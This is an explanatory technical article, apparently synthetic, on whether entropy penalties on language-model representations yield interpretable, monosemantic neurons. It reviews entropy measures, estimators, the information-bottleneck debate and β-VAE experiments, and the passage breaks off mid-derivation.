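# Entropy penalties on the internal representations of language models: do they produce interpretable concepts?

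## What an entropy penalty controls

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Training adjusts the network to reduce prediction error, and nobody designs the numbers to have particular meanings. An entropy penalty is an extra term in the training loss that makes training also lower some measure of the entropy (roughly, the variety) of these numbers. Some researchers hope that the model will then store information about different concepts in separate parts, so that a person inspecting it can find one part for past tense and another for French text.

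Few people have tested that hope directly. One difficulty is that researchers use "entropy" for several different quantities, and lowering one can leave the others unchanged.

### Representations and concepts

A token's representation at a given layer is the vector of activations that the network computes for it there. A neuron is one entry of that vector. A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and recognize. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a concept as a hidden variable with a limited set of values, each a distinct attribute that a human can interpret (tense, plurality, sentiment). In its model, many such variables together generate a text and its next token.

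A neuron is easiest to interpret when it is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one concept. Many neurons are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated concepts, such as French text, chemical formulas and the last lines of emails. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons as overlapping directions in activation space. This does little harm as long as few features are active at once. The usual tool for recovering the individual features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Unlike an SAE, which describes a finished model, an entropy penalty changes the model during training.

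Neither approach guarantees that the pieces are concepts. Liu and colleagues argue that no clear theory links SAE features to human concepts, so researchers have no principled criterion for whether a feature captures a concept. According to their theorem, a language model's representation is, under some assumptions, approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts given the text. The theorem does not require the mixing matrix to give each concept its own neuron. If the theorem is right, we should expect ordinary training to produce neurons that mix concepts, and a penalty would have to separate them.

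### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The Shannon entropy of a random variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), the average number of bits needed to identify its value. *Entropy, and Short Codes* explains entropy with yes/no questions. Suppose a system has four states with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If we ask about the most likely state first, we need one question half the time, two a quarter of the time, and three otherwise, for an average of 1.75 questions. A neuron that is either on or off has an entropy of 1 bit if it is on half the time, 0.469 bits if it is on a tenth of the time, and zero if it never changes.

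Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X, in bits. Suppose a tenth of all tokens are French and one neuron fires on exactly those. Its entropy is 0.469 bits and its conditional entropy given the language is zero, so its mutual information with the language is 0.469 bits. A second neuron that fires on a random tenth of tokens also has an entropy of 0.469 bits, but its mutual information with the language is zero.

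Entropy alone therefore does not distinguish a French detector from a noise generator. In a Cambridge thesis on low-entropy coding, Harpur (1997) notes more generally that information theory alone cannot distinguish useful information from useless information. For example, a speech recognizer should ignore the differences between voices that a speaker-identification system relies on.

In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) trained small transformers (the standard architecture of language models) to turn questions about films into database queries. They divided the range of each activation dimension into equal bins and scaled entropy so that 1 means an even spread over the bins. In their medium-sized model, the entropy per dimension averaged 0.953 at the end of training, and knowing the input token reduced it by only 0.053, to 0.900. Most of the variation in each dimension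 therefore came from something other than the token's identity.

### The loss and the hope behind it

With Z for the representation, the general form of the training loss is

L = L_pred + λ · H(Z)

L_pred is the prediction loss, the average of −log p(actual next token). H(Z) is whichever entropy measure the researcher chooses. The penalty weight λ sets how much H(Z) counts relative to L_pred, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

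This form of objective is older than language models. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, describes an algorithm that codes images as sums of basis patterns. It minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty on each coefficient's activity, such as its absolute value. He groups sparse coding with minimum-entropy coding. However, his reconstruction term favors keeping all the information in the image, whereas a language model's prediction loss favors keeping only what helps predict the next token.

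The argument for expecting an entropy penalty to produce concepts starts from the idea that learning is compression. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), treats compression as a universal principle for learning and entropy minimization as one version of it, with the goal of a "compact and structured representation". Applied to text, the argument is roughly that a modest number of recurring factors generates most of the regularity in language, so a model that has to use few bits does best to keep those factors, store each one once, and drop incidental detail.

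That argument contains two claims, one about which information survives and one about how that information is laid out across neurons. The first can hold without the second, and interpretability depends heavily on the layout.

### Several quantities under one name

Four of the quantities in the table describe representations. The last two describe predictions.

| Quantity | What the probabilities are spread over | Lowest when |
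|---|---|---|
| Joint entropy | whole activation patterns of a layer, across inputs | every input gets the same pattern |
| Per-neuron entropy | the values of one neuron, across inputs | the neuron never changes |
| Context entropy | kinds of context, weighted by one neuron's activity in each | the neuron is active in one kind only |
| Matrix-based entropy | normalized eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between token vectors | all token vectors lie along one line |
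| Output entropy | possible next tokens, for one input | the model is certain of the next token |
| Logit-lens entropy | possible next tokens, decoded from a middle layer | the decoded guess is certain |

These entropies can differ widely for the same neuron. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of tokens, a third of them in French, a third in computer code and a third in poetry. Treated as an on/off variable, it has a per-neuron entropy of 0.08 bits. Its context entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the maximum for three kinds of context. A penalty on per-neuron entropy would barely penalize this neuron, even though it is a textbook case of polysemanticity. Context entropy is closest to what people mean by "one concept per neuron", but it depends entirely on which kinds of context the researcher chose to distinguish.

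Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly token vectors are spread across directions. It is computed from the normalized eigenvalues of the matrix of their inner products. If four vectors of equal length are at right angles to one another, each eigenvalue is 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits. If they form two identical pairs at right angles, the entropy is 1 bit. Rotating the whole activation space changes no inner products, so the entropy stays the same, even though the rotation can turn a layer with one concept per neuron into one where every neuron carries part of every concept.

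The two predictive entropies measure uncertainty about the next token. After the words "the capital of France is", a good model's output entropy is close to zero because nearly all the probability falls on one word, but this doesn't show how many activation patterns the model uses over a million other prompts. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens, which feeds a middle layer's activations straight into the model's output stage to see which next tokens they predict. In four models, the change in the entropy of these predictions from layer to layer tracked the change in the number of candidate tokens, with rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.88. This entropy is therefore useful for following how a prediction narrows or widens through the layers. Penalizing it would make the predictions more confident but would not directly sort the representation into concepts.

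### What the penalty leaves undetermined

Joint entropy depends only on how often each activation pattern occurs, not on what the patterns look like. A one-to-one recoding, which never maps two patterns to the same new pattern, therefore leaves joint entropy unchanged. This means a legible code and a scrambled version of it can have the same joint entropy. If the later layers can unscramble the second code, the prediction loss is also the same, and the training objective favors neither.

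In a network without internal noise, the input determines the representation, and Harpur notes that the entropy of the output then equals its mutual information with the input. With discrete activations, training can therefore lower joint entropy only by giving the same pattern to some inputs that used to get different ones, or by using the existing patterns less evenly. This is close to the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping as little information about the input as accurate prediction allows. It may well remove unneeded information, but it doesn't determine which neuron represents what.

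If the merging continues to its limit, every input gets the same representation and the entropy is zero. Conklin and Smith observe that their per-dimension measure also reaches its minimum when all tokens map to the same vector. Researchers call this outcome collapse, and only the prediction loss prevents it. If λ is too high, the total loss is lowest when the model no longer distinguishes between inputs.

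When activations are real-valued, a network can also lower the penalty by shrinking them. Entropy is usually replaced by differential entropy for continuous variables, and *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) shows that a linear recoding shifts differential entropy by the logarithm of the recoding matrix's determinant. Halving every activation therefore lowers the measure by one bit per neuron without losing information or making any concept clearer, and the next layer can compensate by doubling its weights. Estimating entropy from finite samples of such activations is a separate problem.

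Per-neuron entropy depends on how concepts are laid out across neurons. Suppose a text can contain concept A and concept B, independently, each with probability 0.1. Code 1 gives each concept its own neuron. In code 2, the first neuron fires when the text contains A or B but not both, and the second fires when it contains B.

| Text contains | Probability | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.81 | off, off | off, off |
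| A only | 0.09 | on, off | on, off |
| B only | 0.09 | off, on | on, on |
| both | 0.01 | on, on | off, on |

Both codes have four distinct patterns with the same four probabilities, so both have a joint entropy of 0.938 bits. In code 1, each neuron is on a tenth of the time and has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which sums to 0.938. In code 2, the first neuron is on with probability 0.18 and has an entropy of 0.680 bits, and the two neurons' entropies sum to about 1.149. The extra 0.211 bits are the mutual information between the two neurons. As Atick explains, the entropies of the elements add up to at least the joint entropy, with equality only if the elements are independent. A penalty on the sum therefore favors the legible code, code 1, which makes this example the best case for entropy penalties.

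The penalty distinguishes the two codes only because the concepts are rare. If both concepts instead had probability 0.5, "A or B but not both" would also be true half the time and would be independent of B, so both codes would sum to 2 bits and incur the same penalty.

Rarity is not enough either. Code 3 uses one neuron for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both. When A and B each have probability 0.1, the entropies in code 3 sum to 0.954 bits, only 0.016 more than in code 1, even though concept A is split across two neurons. Other training pressures could easily outweigh so small a difference.

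The problem is worse when concepts are correlated, because the penalty can then favor a code that mixes them. Suppose A is "past tense" and B is "narrative", each is present in half of all texts, and they agree 90% of the time. With one neuron per concept, the total entropy is 2 bits. Code 2 has a total of only 1.469 bits, 0.469 for the neuron that fires when the two concepts disagree and 1 for the narrative neuron, and its neurons are exactly independent. A person could perhaps describe the first neuron as "unexpected tense", but would have to check both neurons to learn the tense. Liu and colleagues allow arbitrary dependencies among concepts in their model of text, which seems realistic, so this case is probably more typical than the independent pair.

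### Barlow's minimum-entropy codes

The idea of lowering the sum of individual entropies comes from neuroscience, where the aim was to help learning rather than legibility. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) considers an animal that has to find out whether an event reliably predicts reward or punishment. To judge that, the animal must know how often the event happens anyway. If the elements of its representation are independent, it can work out the frequency of any combination from the frequencies of the elements alone. The abstract of *Unsupervised Learning* (Barlow, 1989) adds that independent elements make it possible to form associations with logical functions of the elements as well as with the elements themselves.

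In the two-concept example, A and B occur together 1% of the time. Under code 1, the animal estimates this correctly by multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 to get 0.01. Under code 2, "both" means that the first neuron is off and the second is on, so the animal multiplies 0.82 by 0.1 and gets 0.082, about eight times too high.

A minimum-entropy code minimizes the sum of its elements' entropies while keeping all the information. Barlow and colleagues tried to find such codes for keyboard characters. They showed how to construct one when the probabilities of the input states form a geometric progression, which is nearly true of characters in normal text, and how to approximate one by repeatedly recoding pairs and triples of bits in a 7-bit code. They also proved that enlarging the output channel can sometimes lower the entropy. This is consistent with the superposition hypothesis, since a layer may have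 too few neurons for its lowest-entropy code.

A bare entropy penalty leaves out half of the method, the requirement to keep all the information. Atick's objective is the sum of the individual entropies plus an explicit penalty for any loss of joint entropy between input and output. Harpur notes confusion in the literature over whether to maximize or minimize entropy, and recommends doing both, keeping the total high while pushing the individual entropies down to remove the overlap between units. When a researcher adds only a term that lowers entropy to a language model's loss, the prediction loss has to preserve the information, and it preserves less than an explicit term would.

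Even the full recipe produces, at best, independent elements, which a person may not be able to name. Harpur gives up on true minimum entropy for most real data because there are dependencies at every level. Edges combine into lines and lines into objects, and speech sounds combine into words and words into sentences. There is also a proof that unsupervised objectives cannot identify the right concepts without further assumptions.

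In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concedes that he had over-emphasized compression. A tightly compressed code typically has many neurons active at once, each about as often as the others, which makes it hard to count how often any particular thing happens. He came to favor codes that use many neurons but keep few active at a time, so that the statistical structure of the input is explicit. He writes that the best way to code information "depends enormously on the use that is to ...". Being read by a human is an unusual use, so a code that suits next-token prediction very well could still be hard for a person to read.

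### What a successful test has to show

An experiment supports the claim that entropy penalties produce interpretable concepts only if it establishes three things together.

1. Entropy fell. The researchers have to say which entropy they mean, and compare the penalized model with a twin that had the same training and λ = 0. A penalty can change a model by acting as general-purpose regularization, or by shrinking its activations, and neither would be evidence about the hypothesis.

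2. Prediction survived. The loss on unseen text should stay close to the twin's. A collapsed model has superbly low entropy and nothing left to interpret. If the loss rose a little, a fair comparison also needs an unpenalized model that predicts equally badly, since a weaker model may look simpler merely because it has learned less.

3. An independent measure of interpretability improved. Independent means that the measure does not restate the penalty. If training pushed context entropy down, then a higher count of neurons with low context entropy shows that the optimizer worked, and little else. Better candidates include people who try to name what a neuron responds to and then predict its behavior on new text, or a comparison with labeled concepts. Liu and colleagues do the latter for their own method: they check the components they extract against supervised probes on counterfactual pairs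 of texts, which isolate a single concept.

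## How the entropy of activations is estimated

To penalize a layer's entropy, or to check that a penalty lowered it, researchers use substitute measures. Shannon's formula, applied directly to an ordinary network, gives either infinity or a number that training almost never changes. However, a substitute can fall for reasons that have little to do with how much information the layer holds.

### Why the exact value is uninformative

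Suppose a network receives 4,096 different, equally likely inputs. If each produces a different activation vector, the layer's joint entropy is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, even if the vectors differ only in the ninth decimal place. Training can move the vectors, but the entropy stays at 12 bits unless two of them become identical. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) note in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that this almost never happens when the activation function (the function that turns a neuron's summed input into its output) is strictly increasing. One example is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the inputs vary continuously, the layer carries infinite information about them.

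*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) analyzes training with the information bottleneck objective, I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z), where X is the input, Z the representation, Y the target, and β the weight given to information about the target. In a deterministic network (one without internal noise), I(X;Z) equals H(Z), so the paper's results also apply to entropy penalties. With continuous inputs and many common activation functions, the objective is infinite for almost every choice of weights. In other cases it is piecewise constant, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, which gives gradient descent no direction for lowering the loss.

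Text is discrete, so a language model should fall under the piecewise-constant case. If a million equally frequent contexts produce a million different vectors, the joint entropy is 19.9 bits whether the model is well trained or untrained.

To get an entropy estimate that depends on the weights, researchers have to ignore small differences between activations, usually by sorting the activations into bins or adding noise to them. They have to decide which differences are small enough to ignore, and that choice can determine the result.

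### The dispute over compression in small networks

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) proposed analyzing deep networks with the information bottleneck. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on a small classifier with 4,096 possible inputs and layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. They divided the range of each tanh neuron into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. By this estimate, the layers' information about the input rose early in training and then fell over a much longer period. They interpreted the fall as the network discarding irrelevant detail, and argued that it explained why deep networks do well on new data. If they were right, ordinary training would already do much of what an entropy penalty is meant to do.

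Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), then replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The fall disappeared, but the ReLU network still did well on new data.

A single neuron that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight, then applies tanh or ReLU, shows how the activation function affects binned entropy. With tanh, a small weight keeps the outputs near zero, where they occupy a few middle bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the entropy rises. When the weight is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so only the two outermost bins are in use and the entropy drops to about 1 bit. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero, but the outputs for the other half spread over more and more bins as the weight grows,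 so the entropy keeps rising.

The bin edges matter as much as the activation function. Saxe and colleagues repeated the tanh analysis with edges evenly spaced in the neuron's summed input, which puts many narrow bins close to −1 and 1. The compression disappeared in most layers. Goldfeld and colleagues varied the bin size on the same task and found that the curves converged to the full 12 bits (8.3 nats, the unit based on natural logarithms) as the bins shrank. The true information therefore stayed constant while the measured value fell.

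Goldfeld and colleagues argue that the binned numbers still tracked clustering. Over training, the network moved the vectors of inputs with the same label closer together, so more of them landed in the same bins. To check this, they trained networks with random noise added to every hidden neuron, which made the information finite and dependent on the weights. In the noisy tanh network, the information fell during training at the times when clusters tightened. When they added a constraint that kept most neurons away from −1 and 1, both the clusters and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Test accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it.

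This undermines the original claim. Compression can occur when noise makes it meaningful, but a network can perform well without it. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) survey the dispute in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* and likewise treat clustering as the phenomenon of interest. Clustering is a kind of simplification that an entropy penalty might well encourage. But it depends on distances between whole vectors, so two layers can have the same clusters while dividing concepts among their neurons quite differently.

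When Saxe and colleagues gave networks inputs with a relevant and an irrelevant part, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. Total information is therefore an unreliable measure of how well a network ignores irrelevant input.

### Why binning fails in large layers

The small classifier had at most 10 neurons in any hidden layer after the input-sized one. Binning fails in much larger layers because the number of possible bin combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Goldfeld and colleagues applied it to a classifier of handwritten digit images, using only two bins per neuron, one for negative values and one for positive. The measured entropy stayed near ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, throughout training, which means that nearly every one of the 10,000 test images had its own combination.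 One layer had 128 neurons, so even two bins per neuron gave 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, about 3 × 10³⁸.

Standard binning can also take too much memory. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model with 64 layers of 5,120 dimensions reading 512 tokens. With 50 bins, a single text would require a table of about 8.4 billion entries. Grouping the vectors into clusters and treating each cluster as a bin takes much less memory, but researchers have to run a clustering algorithm for every layer and every saved version of the model before assigning vectors to bins. To use the entropy estimate as a penalty, they would presumably have to keep repeating the clustering as the vectors changed during training.

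Averaging entropy over individual neurons, as Conklin and Smith do, is an alternative that takes less computation. Goldfeld and colleagues also found that the entropy of individual neurons in one layer of the digit classifier fell even while the estimate for whole layers stayed at its maximum. However, the average counts two neurons that always agree the same as two independent ones, and Conklin and Smith acknowledge that it has a limited ability to track dependencies between dimensions.

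The bins run from each dimension's smallest observed value to its largest, so multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change the entropy estimate. A model therefore can't lower the estimate by shrinking its activations, but it can do so by producing a few extreme values. Suppose a neuron's values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With 10 bins, the estimated entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If one token in a thousand now produces a value of 100, each bin becomes about 10 units wide and all the ordinary values fall into the first. The estimate drops to 0.011 bits, although the ordinary values are as varied as before.

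Hard bins also have the problem that Amjad and Geiger identified. A slight change in an activation usually leaves it in the same bin, so the gradient is zero. Binning can be useful for inspecting a trained model, but a penalty needs a smoother estimate.

### What samples can guarantee

Even unlimited memory would not solve the problem of having too few samples. Suppose we observe 1,000 activation patterns and all of them are different. There might be 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely patterns or only a million, since 1,000 draws from a million contain no repeats about 61% of the time. If there are a million, the entropy is 19.9 bits, and a method that reported more than that whenever it saw no repeats would overestimate the entropy most of the time.

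McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, turned a similar argument into a theorem. It applies to any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, provided the bound holds at least 99% of the time for every distribution. With at least 50 samples, such a method will return no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. That limit is about 47 bits for a million samples and 67 for a billion. The same kind of limit applies to entropy.

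A language model's activations at a given token can depend on all the text before it. If each token carries, say, 3 bits, a hundred tokens have an entropy of 300 bits, and the activations of a layer that gives every such text a different vector have at least that much entropy. By the theorem's formula, certifying an entropy of 300 bits would take around 10⁴⁴ samples.

The theorem covers only guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimator without such a guarantee may still be accurate on real activations, and assumptions about the distribution can help. The limits also don't apply to upper bounds. A researcher can choose any probability model q for a discrete variable z and average −log q(z) over samples. In expectation, this cross-entropy is never below the true entropy, and McAllester and Stratos show that ordinary samples can estimate it even when it is large. An upper bound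 is useful for a penalty because the researcher wants the entropy to be low. But the bound can also fall because q fits the activations better, with no change in their entropy.

Even with added noise, estimating entropy takes many samples. Goldfeld and colleagues calculated that their theorem required 4 billion samples to keep the error within about 0.8 nats for their small noisy classifier, although in practice their estimate stopped changing at around 4 million. But any good estimator of this type needs exponentially more samples as the number of neurons grows, and a language model's layer typically has thousands. The methods used on language models avoid this problem by measuring something easier to estimate than joint entropy.

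### Soft entropy

Soft entropy lets each activation belong partly to several bins instead of wholly to one. Henry Conklin introduced it in 2025, and Conklin and colleagues later used it to track language models during pretraining.

1. Scale each token's activation vector z to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw m reference directions w₁, …, w_m at random, uniformly over all directions. Conklin and colleagues use m = 100.
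3. Compute the cosine between each token's vector and each reference direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Divide the cosines by a small number ε, the temperature, and apply a softmax. This turns them into m positive weights that sum to 1: qᵢ(z) = exp(cos(z, wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, wⱼ)/ε).
5. Average these weights over all tokens to get q̄₁, …, q̄_m.
6. Take the entropy of the average and divide by its maximum, log m: H_soft = −(1/log m) Σ q̄ᵢ log q̄ᵢ.

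The weights have to be averaged over tokens before the entropy is computed. Suppose there are only two reference directions, and one token has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 while another has 0.1 and 0.9. The average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so the soft entropy is 1, the maximum. If both tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the soft entropy is 0.469.

The temperature matters because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. With d = 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 1/√d, or 0.016 in size. Without the division, the softmax would give all reference directions almost equal weight, and every layer would look evenly spread. Conklin and colleagues choose ε so that the largest possible departure from an even spread, in a smoothed version of the distribution, equals log m. For large d this gives approximately

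ε ≈ 1/√(2d log m),

with the natural logarithm. For d = 4,096 and m = 100, ε is about 0.005. A typical cosine of 0.016 then becomes about 3 after the division, and the result is the same for any large d, which is what makes layers of different widths comparable. In their experiments the team used tighter numerical bounds instead of this approximation.

Soft entropy could in principle serve as a penalty, because every step has a usable gradient and the reference directions need no fitting. However, it is a coarse measure. With 100 reference directions, the unnormalized value cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, however many distinct patterns the layer has, although Conklin and colleagues describe the estimator as converging to the true entropy. They found that using 50 directions changed the exact values but not the overall trends, which supports using soft entropy to compare checkpoints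 of one model but gives less reason to trust the absolute values.

If a layer collapsed so that every token had the same vector, it would score around 0.4 rather than zero, by a rough calculation with m = 100 and the temperature above. This is because a single direction still puts some weight on several references, as in the two-token case that gave 0.469.

Soft entropy also ignores vector length, so two tokens count as identical if their vectors point the same way, even if one vector is ten times longer. Conklin and colleagues defend this partly by citing work in which vector length mostly reflects word frequency. More important for interpretability, the reference directions are no more likely to lie along the axes that correspond to neurons than along any others. Rotating all the activations therefore leaves the expected soft entropy unchanged, so a penalty on it does not favor one concept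 per neuron.

### Matrix-based entropy

Matrix-based entropy uses no bins and no reference directions. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, compute it from the token vectors of a single text. They stack the L token vectors as the rows of a matrix Z and form K = ZZᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between tokens. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K and tr(K) is their sum, the shares pᵢ = λᵢ/tr(K) add up to 1, and the entropy of order α is

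S_α = (1/(1 − α)) · log Σ pᵢ^α.

As α approaches 1, this becomes the Shannon form, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which Skean and colleagues use by default. It reaches its maximum, log L, when the token vectors have equal lengths and are orthogonal. The formula is smooth enough for gradient descent, and researchers have used it as a penalty in pretraining a GPT model.

The pᵢ are shares of squared length along different directions, not probabilities of activation patterns, so the entropy depends on the text as well as the model. Skean and colleagues found that entropy in the middle layers fell as they replaced more tokens in 1,000 Wikipedia prompts with copies of a single token. Random tokens raised it, and longer prompts raised the unnormalized entropy. A fair comparison between a penalized model and its unpenalized twin therefore has to use the same texts.

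The measure can also mislead on identical texts. Take two tokens with the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their inner product is 0, K is the identity matrix, both eigenvalues are 1, and the entropy is 1 bit. Now add the same vector, (0, 0, 10), to both. The tokens become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and

K = [101, 100; 100, 101].

Its eigenvalues are 201 and 1, so their shares of the total are 0.995 and 0.005, and the entropy falls to about 0.045 bits. Yet the distance between the two tokens is still √2, and a later layer that reads only the first two coordinates receives the same input as before. Training can therefore reduce the entropy by 95% by adding a constant to one coordinate.

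Shared vectors shorter than 10 also lower the entropy substantially, to 0.811 bits at length 1 and 0.286 bits at length 3. Soft entropy can be lowered in the same way, because a shared vector of length 10 raises the cosine between the two tokens from 0 to 0.99, and both then put similar weights on the reference directions.

Subtracting the average token vector before forming K would remove the effect of any shared vector, but training could still lower the entropy by stretching one of the directions in which tokens differ. If the original two tokens become (10, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the uncentered entropy is 0.080 bits, but the next layer can undo the change by dividing the first coordinate by 10. In a longer text, stretching one direction has a similar effect even after centering.

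Rotating the activations leaves this measure unchanged because it leaves K unchanged. If R is a rotation matrix, Z becomes ZR and K becomes ZRRᵀZᵀ, which equals ZZᵀ. Take the two tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), where each neuron responds to one token. A rotation by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so the first neuron now responds to both tokens with opposite signs and the second responds to both equally. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases. If a penalty on matrix-based entropy produced neurons with one concept each, something else in the model or its training would therefore have to be aligning the concepts with the neurons.

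### The variational information bottleneck

The measures so far bin the activations or add noise to them only for measurement. Saxe and colleagues consider this somewhat arbitrary, since the network itself has no bins or noise. They describe linear networks that compute the same output from the same input but differ in measured information when the researcher assumes a fixed amount of noise. The halving and doubling described earlier is a simple example, because the assumed noise hides more of the differences between inputs when the activations are smaller.

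The variational information bottleneck puts the noise into the network. For each input x, the network computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every neuron in the chosen layer. During training, it draws each neuron's activation at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and passes the noisy value to the later layers. A small amount of noise need not be harmful. When Goldfeld and colleagues added noise with a fixed standard deviation to their digit classifier, it made 51 errors at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5, compared with 50 without noise.

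With real noise, the information I(X;Z) is finite and depends on the weights. It equals the average, over inputs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(z|x), the distribution of activations for one input, and p(z), their distribution over all inputs. This divergence, written KL(p‖r), is the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from p using a code designed for r, and it is never negative. Since p(z) is unknown, the method replaces it with a fixed reference distribution r(z), usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each neuron. The average divergence then satisfies

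average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖r(z)).

The last term cannot be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the information. For one neuron and one input, the left side equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. The training loss is the prediction loss plus λ times the sum of this quantity over neurons, averaged over inputs. This penalty is easy to compute and differentiate, and it doesn't require estimating a distribution in thousands of dimensions.

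The bound can be far too high. Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each half. The neuron carries almost exactly 1 bit, but the penalty is 3.33 bits. If training widens the standard deviation to 0.3, the penalty drops by nearly half, to 1.80 bits. The neuron still separates the same two groups of inputs and carries more than 0.99 bits, because the groups' activations hardly overlap.

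The neurons are independent under the reference distribution, so dependence between them increases the last term. This resembles Barlow's preference for independent elements, and it may be why some researchers expect the method to separate different factors. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's survey mentions work that argues for this, along with experiments in which the variational method improved performance on new data and robustness to deliberately altered inputs. Neither result measures whether people can interpret the neurons.

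The pressure toward independent neurons is also weak. If the noise is equal in all neurons, rotating the means changes neither I(X;Z) nor the mismatch with the reference distribution, so the penalty is the same for an interpretable layout and a rotated one. If noise levels differ between neurons, a rotated layout would need correlated noise, which the usual setup doesn't allow. The penalty can then favor some layouts over others, but which ones it favors depends on how precisely the network must represent each direction, and the directions that need high precision may not correspond to concepts.

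Amjad and Geiger doubt that the bottleneck principle explains the good results. They attribute the results to the changes researchers made to get it working, such as adding noise and replacing mutual information with a better-behaved bound. Like joint entropy, mutual information doesn't change under one-to-one recoding, so in a deterministic network the original objective does not favor a simple or robust representation over a convoluted one. They suggest designing penalties that directly enforce the desired properties. They also doubt that independence is the right property for legibility, since features people understand, such as an object's size and weight, are often correlated.

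The table includes binning for comparison, although its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

| Estimator | What it measures | Differentiable | Main biases | How training could lower it without simplifying anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint binning | how many bin combinations the inputs occupy | no | stuck near the log of the sample size in wide layers; depends on bin edges | with fixed bins, shrink all activations and enlarge the next layer's weights |
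| Per-neuron binning | spread of each neuron's values, averaged over neurons | no | misses dependencies between neurons; sensitive to outliers | produce a rare extreme value that stretches the bins |
| Soft entropy | spread of token directions around m random references | yes | ignores vector length; cannot exceed log m; stays above zero after collapse | add a large shared vector to every token |
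| Matrix-based entropy | how evenly one text's token vectors fill different directions | yes | dominated by the longest directions; depends on text length and repetition | add a large shared vector, or stretch one direction |
| Variational bottleneck | upper bound on the information that survives the added noise | yes | too high when activations don't match the reference distribution | widen the noise where groups of inputs are already far apart |

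## Whether compression alone can find the right concepts: experiments on image models

Researchers tested the hope behind entropy penalties, that compression alone can find the right concepts, on image models years before anyone tried it on a language model. Images suit such a test because a program can draw them from a short list of known factors, such as an object's shape, size and position. Researchers can then check whether a network trained only on the images represents each factor with a separate variable. Such a representation is called disentangled.

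### The β-VAE and its penalty

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a variational information bottleneck with the image itself as the target. An encoder network gives each of a few latent variables a mean plus random noise, and a decoder network tries to rebuild the image x from the resulting values, z. In 2017, Higgins and colleagues proposed the β-VAE, which minimizes

L = −log p(x|z) + β · KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)),

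averaged over images and random draws. The first term is the reconstruction loss. In the second, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for one image, and p(z) is the fixed reference distribution. The weight β does the job of λ in an entropy penalty, and β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE.

The average of the KL term is an upper bound on the information I(x;z), so β sets how heavily the loss penalizes information. Suppose that encoding an object's position adds 2 nats to the KL term and lowers the reconstruction loss by 10, while encoding its exact shade adds 1 nat and lowers the reconstruction loss by 3. At β = 1, encoding either one lowers the total loss. At β = 4, encoding position still lowers the total loss, because the penalty rises by 8 and the reconstruction loss falls by 10, but encoding shade increases it, because the penalty rises by 4 and the reconstruction loss falls by only 3.

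This explains which information survives, but not why each surviving factor should get its own variable. Part of the reason for expecting that lies in what else the KL term contains. Averaged over images, it splits into three parts:

average KL = I(x;z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ)‖p(zⱼ)).

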